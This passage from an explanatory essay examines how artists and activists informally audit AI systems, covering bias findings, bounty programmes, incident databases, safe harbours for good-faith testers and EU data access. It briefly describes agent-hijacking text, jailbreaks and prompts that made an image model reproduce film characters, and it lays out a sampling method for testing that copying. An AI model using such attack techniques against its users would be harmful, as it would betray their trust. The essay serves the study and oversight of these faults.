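The opposing view is that fixing a harm is worthwhile no matter who profits. The organisers of the DEF CON contest told CyberScoop that companies would need red-teaming to deploy generative models safely. If a chatbot stops giving people false information about how to vote, voters benefit, even though its developer also avoids embarrassment. Salvaggio, who compares AI companies to polluters who spill oil and leave the people on the coast to clean it up, partly agrees, and thinks people have to do the work because the companies aren't doing it.

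The answer depends largely on who was benefiting from the fault. When engineers repaired the browser bugs that JODI used, artists lost a material and few other people gained much. Stopping a captioning system from labelling mosques as churches helps its users and takes no useful freedom from anyone. Fisher's question is therefore a much stronger objection to helping with repairs like the browser fixes than with repairs like the captioning one.

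Whether artists should help improve face recognition is harder to judge. A company that reduces its system's errors on darker-skinned women treats them more fairly, but it may also be able to sell the police a better surveillance tool. So an artist could reasonably publish the errors and refuse to help fix them.

Artists are sometimes credited with closing loopholes that never existed. In the DEF CON talk, Salvaggio described Bridle's salt circle as a trap for autonomous vehicles and said it "was fixed with an update". But the car in Bridle's video had a human driver, so a manufacturer had nothing to fix.

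Testers may have a fair claim to payment even when a repair clearly helps the public. Even if OpenAI had fixed every bug they reported, the Sora artists could still have objected to finding bugs without pay.

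## What could informal audits add to AI oversight?

Informal audits could help AI oversight in three main ways: by suggesting faults that nobody has thought to test for, by helping the public understand AI systems, and by producing evidence that the developer does not control. The case for the first is fairly strong, but the case for the second rests mostly on what artists say about their own work. The third matters most when a company would rather not look into a possible fault. In all three cases, a finding must still reach somebody who can act on it.

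### New things to test for

The artist Anna Ridler tried to reduce bias in an image-generating model by training it on what she called a "super-balanced dataset", but its pictures were still unrepresentative. *AI in the Public Eye* (Hemment, Currie and colleagues, 2023) quotes her as saying that she was finding things the academic papers didn't mention. If she was right, an auditor who checked only the balance of the training data would approve models that still produced skewed pictures.

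Ridler gives no figures, so this is a lead for researchers rather than a result. Another of her projects would be easier to check. She compiled a dictionary of the iPhone's automatic corrections and noticed that words about sexuality, homosexuality and drugs were the most likely to be changed. A tester could type those words and equally common neutral ones into the same version of the software and count the corrections.

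Formal auditors need the leads that informal audits can provide. In *AI auditing*, Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) divide an audit into four stages: discovering a harm, choosing a standard, measuring the system against it, and communicating the result. They found that academic studies concentrated on measurement and rarely dealt with discovery or communication. Artists and activists tend to be stronger at discovery and communication than at measurement. Buolamwini's white mask is the best example of combining the two kinds of work, because it led to a question that she then investigated through measurement.

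However, people remember the mask because the measurement confirmed the suspicion, and nobody has counted the artists' hunches that were never confirmed. An AI engineer who took part in Hemment and colleagues' study also worried that much of this art touches only "a superficial aspect of algorithms". Artists point out that data is biased and that collecting it takes human labour, which engineers already know. This criticism is fair for works that illustrate a familiar problem, but it applies less to Ridler's result, which contradicted her expectations.

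### What do audiences learn?

Hemment and colleagues wanted to know how art could improve public understanding of AI. They held three online workshops in July and August 2020, in which Ridler, Jake Elwes and Caroline Sinders discussed their art with AI engineers, social scientists and philosophers. The researchers also interviewed the artists and sorted the transcripts by theme. All three artists are co-authors of the paper.

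The artists described several ways of teaching people about AI. Ridler displays whole datasets, including thousands of tulip photographs she labelled by hand, so visitors can see how much human work a model depends on. Sinders invites people to build a system with her, one step at a time. Elwes projected AI-generated birds into a natural landscape, and recalled that an art audience unfamiliar with the subject ended up discussing datasets and training.

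The study concludes that art can help people learn through experience. It gives a plausible account of how, but it collected no data from audiences to show that art has this effect. Some participants also had doubts. One social scientist warned against assuming that people dislike a technology because they do not understand it, and another participant pointed out that people happily board planes without knowing how they work.

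Art can also leave people with false beliefs. One participant objected to works that describe machines as dreaming, and some later accounts of Bridle's salt circle described the car as autonomous, though it had a human driver. Ridler said she likes to leave 10 to 20 percent of a work for the audience to figure out. That may make better art, but an audit has to state its findings clearly.

A museum could test the claim about public understanding quite cheaply. It could randomly assign volunteers to see an artwork or read a short article about the same system, then ask both groups what the system does and what the work or article had proved. Asking again three months later would show whether they remembered. Visitor numbers and press coverage measure only how many people a work reached, not what they understood.

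### Who chooses the question?

A company that commissions an audit can limit what the auditor looks at. Birhane and colleagues describe how HireVue, which sells software for assessing job applicants, hired the consultancy ORCAA to audit some of its tools. HireVue set the scope, and critics later accused it of misrepresenting the findings. HireVue did not say it would change its practices and stop using facial analysis until a campaign group filed a formal complaint with the FTC.

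Uninvited artists and activists choose their own target and decide when to publish. But they usually know much less about the system than an auditor working for the company. Birhane and colleagues also note that companies can easily ignore outsiders or retaliate against them. Even an artist who is independent of the developer isn't necessarily impartial, because artists may depend on a festival's commission and have an interest in a startling result.

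Birhane and colleagues think an audit's goal, target, design and communication can matter much more than whether the auditor works inside or outside the company. Independence is probably most valuable when the company has a reason not to investigate a question. Midjourney, for example, had little to gain from finding out how easily its model copied films.

### Why do many audits change nothing?

Birhane and colleagues collected 341 academic papers on auditing from 2018 to 2022, along with examples from journalism, campaign groups, government, law firms and consultancies. They found that only some audits led to consequences such as a redesigned product, a fine or a ban. Few academic papers presented their findings with a demand for change. The word "accountability" appeared in 14 percent of the abstracts of papers that audited products, models or algorithms, and in 9 percent of those that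 audited datasets. An abstract's wording is weak evidence of what happened after an audit, but it gives some idea of the researchers' aims.

They judged that journalists' audits had the most impact. Work by ProPublica and The Markup helped bring about legal action that made Facebook stop using one of its advertising tools for housing. It also helped end the use of a liver-allocation algorithm that favoured rich, urban patients. Campaigners also had successes, such as when the ACLU won a court order stopping algorithm-determined cuts to support for disabled people in Idaho.

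This comparison favors journalism, because Birhane and colleagues examined two of its most prominent outlets but a wide range of academic papers. They also acknowledge that academic work may take years to have an effect. Their practical advice is more convincing than their ranking. They say an audit is more likely to have an effect if it names a specific target and says what should change and who should change it. They draw partly on Raji and Buolamwini's follow-up to Gender Shades, which calls for some caution because Raji co-wrote both papers.

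Southen's work on Midjourney followed some of this advice by naming the product and publishing exact prompts that the film studios could use in their lawsuit. If he had shown the same pictures in a gallery as a general comment on AI and originality, the studios' lawyers would have had much less to use.

### Where can a finding go?

The developer is usually the first place to send a finding, since it can fix the fault. In March 2026 OpenAI (2026) opened a public bounty programme for safety problems that are not ordinary security bugs. It covers, for example, text that hijacks a user's AI agent, if the attack works at least half the time. The programme excludes jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to break its rules. OpenAI may consider other flaws if they lead directly to user harm and have a specific fix.

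Many of artists' findings would not fit. An image filter that treats women's bodies as more sexual than men's probably has no single fix, nor does a model that can only draw cheerful, symmetrical pictures. A bias bounty like Twitter's suits such findings better, but most have been temporary, so an artist cannot count on one being open.

A public incident database accepts more kinds of fault. The AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit, takes reports from anyone, and its editors decide how to classify them. It defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm involving an AI system. A false traffic jam that sent a driver the wrong way might qualify, but a demonstration on an empty street probably would not. Researchers can search the database for patterns, but it can't make a company do anything.

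Regulators can impose penalties, but only if the finding points to a breach of a law they enforce. Britain's data protection regulator fined TikTok £12.7 million for misusing children's data, as Birhane and colleagues note. Someone taking an artwork to a regulator should therefore identify the law, the people affected and the company responsible. The complaint about HireVue shows that a campaign group can do this without doing the original audit itself.

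### A promise not to sue or suspend

A safe harbour is a promise or rule that protects people who test a system in good faith. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposed that AI companies offer two kinds. Southen is a co-author, and the paper cites his repeated suspensions by Midjourney as an example.

The first kind of protection is legal. A company would promise not to sue good-faith testers, treat their work as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and waive any terms of service that forbade it. The second kind, which Southen needed more, is technical. A company would try not to penalise testers, let them appeal against account suspensions, and restore accounts it had wrongly closed.

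In return, testers would have to respect other people's privacy, avoid disrupting the service, report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. Southen posted his pictures of Iron Man almost immediately, so he might not have qualified. A 90-day wait is reasonable for a flaw that criminals could exploit, but harder to justify for pictures like his.

People with bad intentions might claim to be researchers, so Longpre and colleagues would make protection depend on what a person had done, which a court or reviewer could examine afterwards. Anyone who broke the rules would lose protection. Longpre and colleagues also insist that the company shouldn't be the sole judge of good faith, because it could then withdraw its promise from anyone whose findings it disliked.

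Protecting testers' accounts is harder, because a company has to decide quickly whether a suspicious user is a tester or an attacker. Longpre and colleagues suggest letting universities and non-profits approve testers in advance. This could work well for academics but might exclude an artist with no institution. Their alternative, an independent appeals process, would be fairer to artists because it considers their conduct rather than their employer.

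Neither promise would prevent a criminal prosecution. A HackerOne executive says in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that the US Justice Department's policy on good-faith security research "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research".

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Longpre and a larger group of colleagues, extended the proposal to include a standard form for reporting flaws, disclosure programmes that cover much more than security, and a shared centre to pass reports to every company affected. The centre would be particularly useful for findings like Southen's. He and Marcus saw the same copying in OpenAI's DALL-E 3, and through the centre they could have reached both developers with one report.

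### Who has adopted a safe harbour?

In 2024, none of the seven developers that Longpre and colleagues examined offered comprehensive protection, according to Stanford HAI, a research institute. Several had safe harbours, but mainly for traditional security research. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to "academic model safety research" after reading an early draft of the proposal. It remained unclear what this covered, and an artist might struggle to show that an artwork was academic.

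On 20 January 2026, HackerOne (2026), a company that runs bug bounties for other firms, launched a safe harbour for AI research that its customers can adopt. HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* resembles the legal half of Longpre and colleagues' proposal. It covers tests for any "unintended outcome", which could include a cultural bias, and exempts testers from terms of service that would restrict their tests. It does not mention appeals or restoring accounts. The launch announcement listed Anthropic among HackerOne's customers but named no company that had adopted the safe harbour.

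In its bounty policy, dated 7 May 2026, Anthropic promises not to sue people who research and report vulnerabilities in good faith. But Anthropic decides what counts as good faith "in our sole determination", the kind of condition that Longpre and colleagues criticised two years earlier. Testers must be working for the "sole purpose" of finding and reporting vulnerabilities, which seems to exclude someone who also plans an exhibition. They also need written confirmation from the company before telling anyone else what they found.

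The programme covers Anthropic's code and infrastructure, not its models' outputs. The company asks people to report harmful responses and jailbreaks by email, but it is unclear whether the legal promise protects people who do so. The field for HackerOne's AI safe harbour is empty in the policy's online record. Anthropic had included HackerOne's older safe harbour, which covers security research, in a disclosure programme that has since closed.

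A public comparison of companies would help testers if it measured how well each company's policy protects them. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators. The average score was about 40, and Midjourney and xAI came last with 14. The safe-harbour indicator measures whether a developer discloses its policy on suing good-faith testers, so a company could in principle earn the point with a policy that offers little protection.

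*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends safe harbours that cover both lawsuits and account suspensions, and notes that companies can offer them by contract without waiting for legislation. That is probably the quickest route in the United States. Three major proposals to regulate frontier AI were before Congress in early December 2026, but none had become law, as Transformer reported that month in *The strongest AI bills yet*. One of them, the draft SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, but that alone would not protect someone testing a product from home.

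### Can an artist ask for platform data?

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers two ways to request data from the largest online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Both are for research into "systemic risks", such as threats to elections, fundamental rights or children. The article doesn't cover AI models in general, so it is more useful for studying a video site's recommender system than an image generator.

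Researchers can ask through a national regulator for data that is not public, such as records of what a platform recommended. To qualify, they must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and publish their results free of charge. They have been able to apply under the detailed rules since October 2025. An artist without an institution does not qualify, but one who works at an art school might if the school carries out research on a non-profit basis.

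Article 40 drops the requirement to belong to a research organisation for data that is already public on the platform. It mentions researchers at non-profit bodies as an example, so an independent artist could argue for access by showing a serious research plan, separate funding and secure storage. But the platform handles the request first and may not accept that an artist is a researcher. The artist must also use the data solely for research, which could rule out putting it in an installation.

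The simplest solution is to work with somebody who qualifies. Kihara, for example, could have brought the six invented viewers of TheirTube to a university team, which could have asked for data on how YouTube treated real accounts with similar interests. The artist would contribute the question and the public display, and the university would take responsibility for the data.

### From an artwork to usable evidence

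Southen's "screencap" prompt produced a striking result. The next step in turning that result into evidence would have been to measure how often such prompts returned famous characters.

| Step | What Southen and Marcus had | What a fuller test would add |
|---|---|---|
| Record the system | An early version of Midjourney V6 | The exact settings and account type for every picture |
| Record the inputs and time | Published prompts, from about two weeks of testing | A dated log of every attempt, including failures |
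| Repeat | Some prompts that gave nearly the same picture every time | The same number of attempts for each prompt |
| Draw a sample | Prompts chosen while exploring | Prompts drawn at random from a list fixed in advance |
| Notify | Public posts | A report to the developer with a date for publication |
| Publish | Hundreds of striking examples | Every result, with the method |

Suppose the testers write a list of 2,000 short, generic prompts that name no film, character or actor, and draw 200 at random. They run each one five times, which gives 1,000 pictures. Two people who haven't seen the prompts then decide separately whether each picture shows a recognisable character, and a third settles any disagreements.

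If 20 of the 200 prompts produce a character at least once, the rate is 10 percent. Allowing for chance, the rate for the whole list is probably between 7 and 15 percent. The calculation treats the 200 prompts, rather than the 1,000 pictures, as the sample because five pictures from the same prompt are likely to resemble one another. The result would apply only to prompts like those on the list, since ordinary users may type very different things.

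The testers should save the complete log outside the company's service before notifying it, in case they lose their accounts as Southen did. They could also give a dated copy to a university or journalist. Their report to the company should include the prompts, the settings, the count and a proposed publication date. For a copying fault, two or three weeks would give the company time to reply or correct a mistake. A fault that could help someone hurt people would justify a longer delay, and perhaps permanently withholding some details.

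None of this has to make the work less interesting as art. Ridler's tulips show that a gallery can display thousands of labelled pictures at once. The testers could cover a wall with all 1,000 results in the order they appeared. Iron Man would appear occasionally among the dull ones, and visitors could see the rate for themselves.

### Models that outsiders cannot reach

Artists and activists can usually test only what a company has released, and the leading laboratories have stronger unreleased models. Those models can already affect people outside the company if staff use them for research or to build the next product. A company can also give a model to selected organisations first, as Anthropic did when it let launch partners, and then more than 40 other organisations, use Mythos Preview for defensive security work.

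Government institutes and specialist evaluators sometimes test models before release, and some may work inside the company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests including a safe harbour in the agreements that such evaluators sign. This would protect only the people covered by the agreement, so an artist using an ordinary account would not benefit from it.

Informal auditors could still influence those tests by publishing their prompts and methods in a reusable form. An evaluator with access could run the 200 prompts on an unreleased image generator and compare the rate with the public generator's. The artist would have to trust the evaluator's account, because nobody outside could repeat the test until the model was released.
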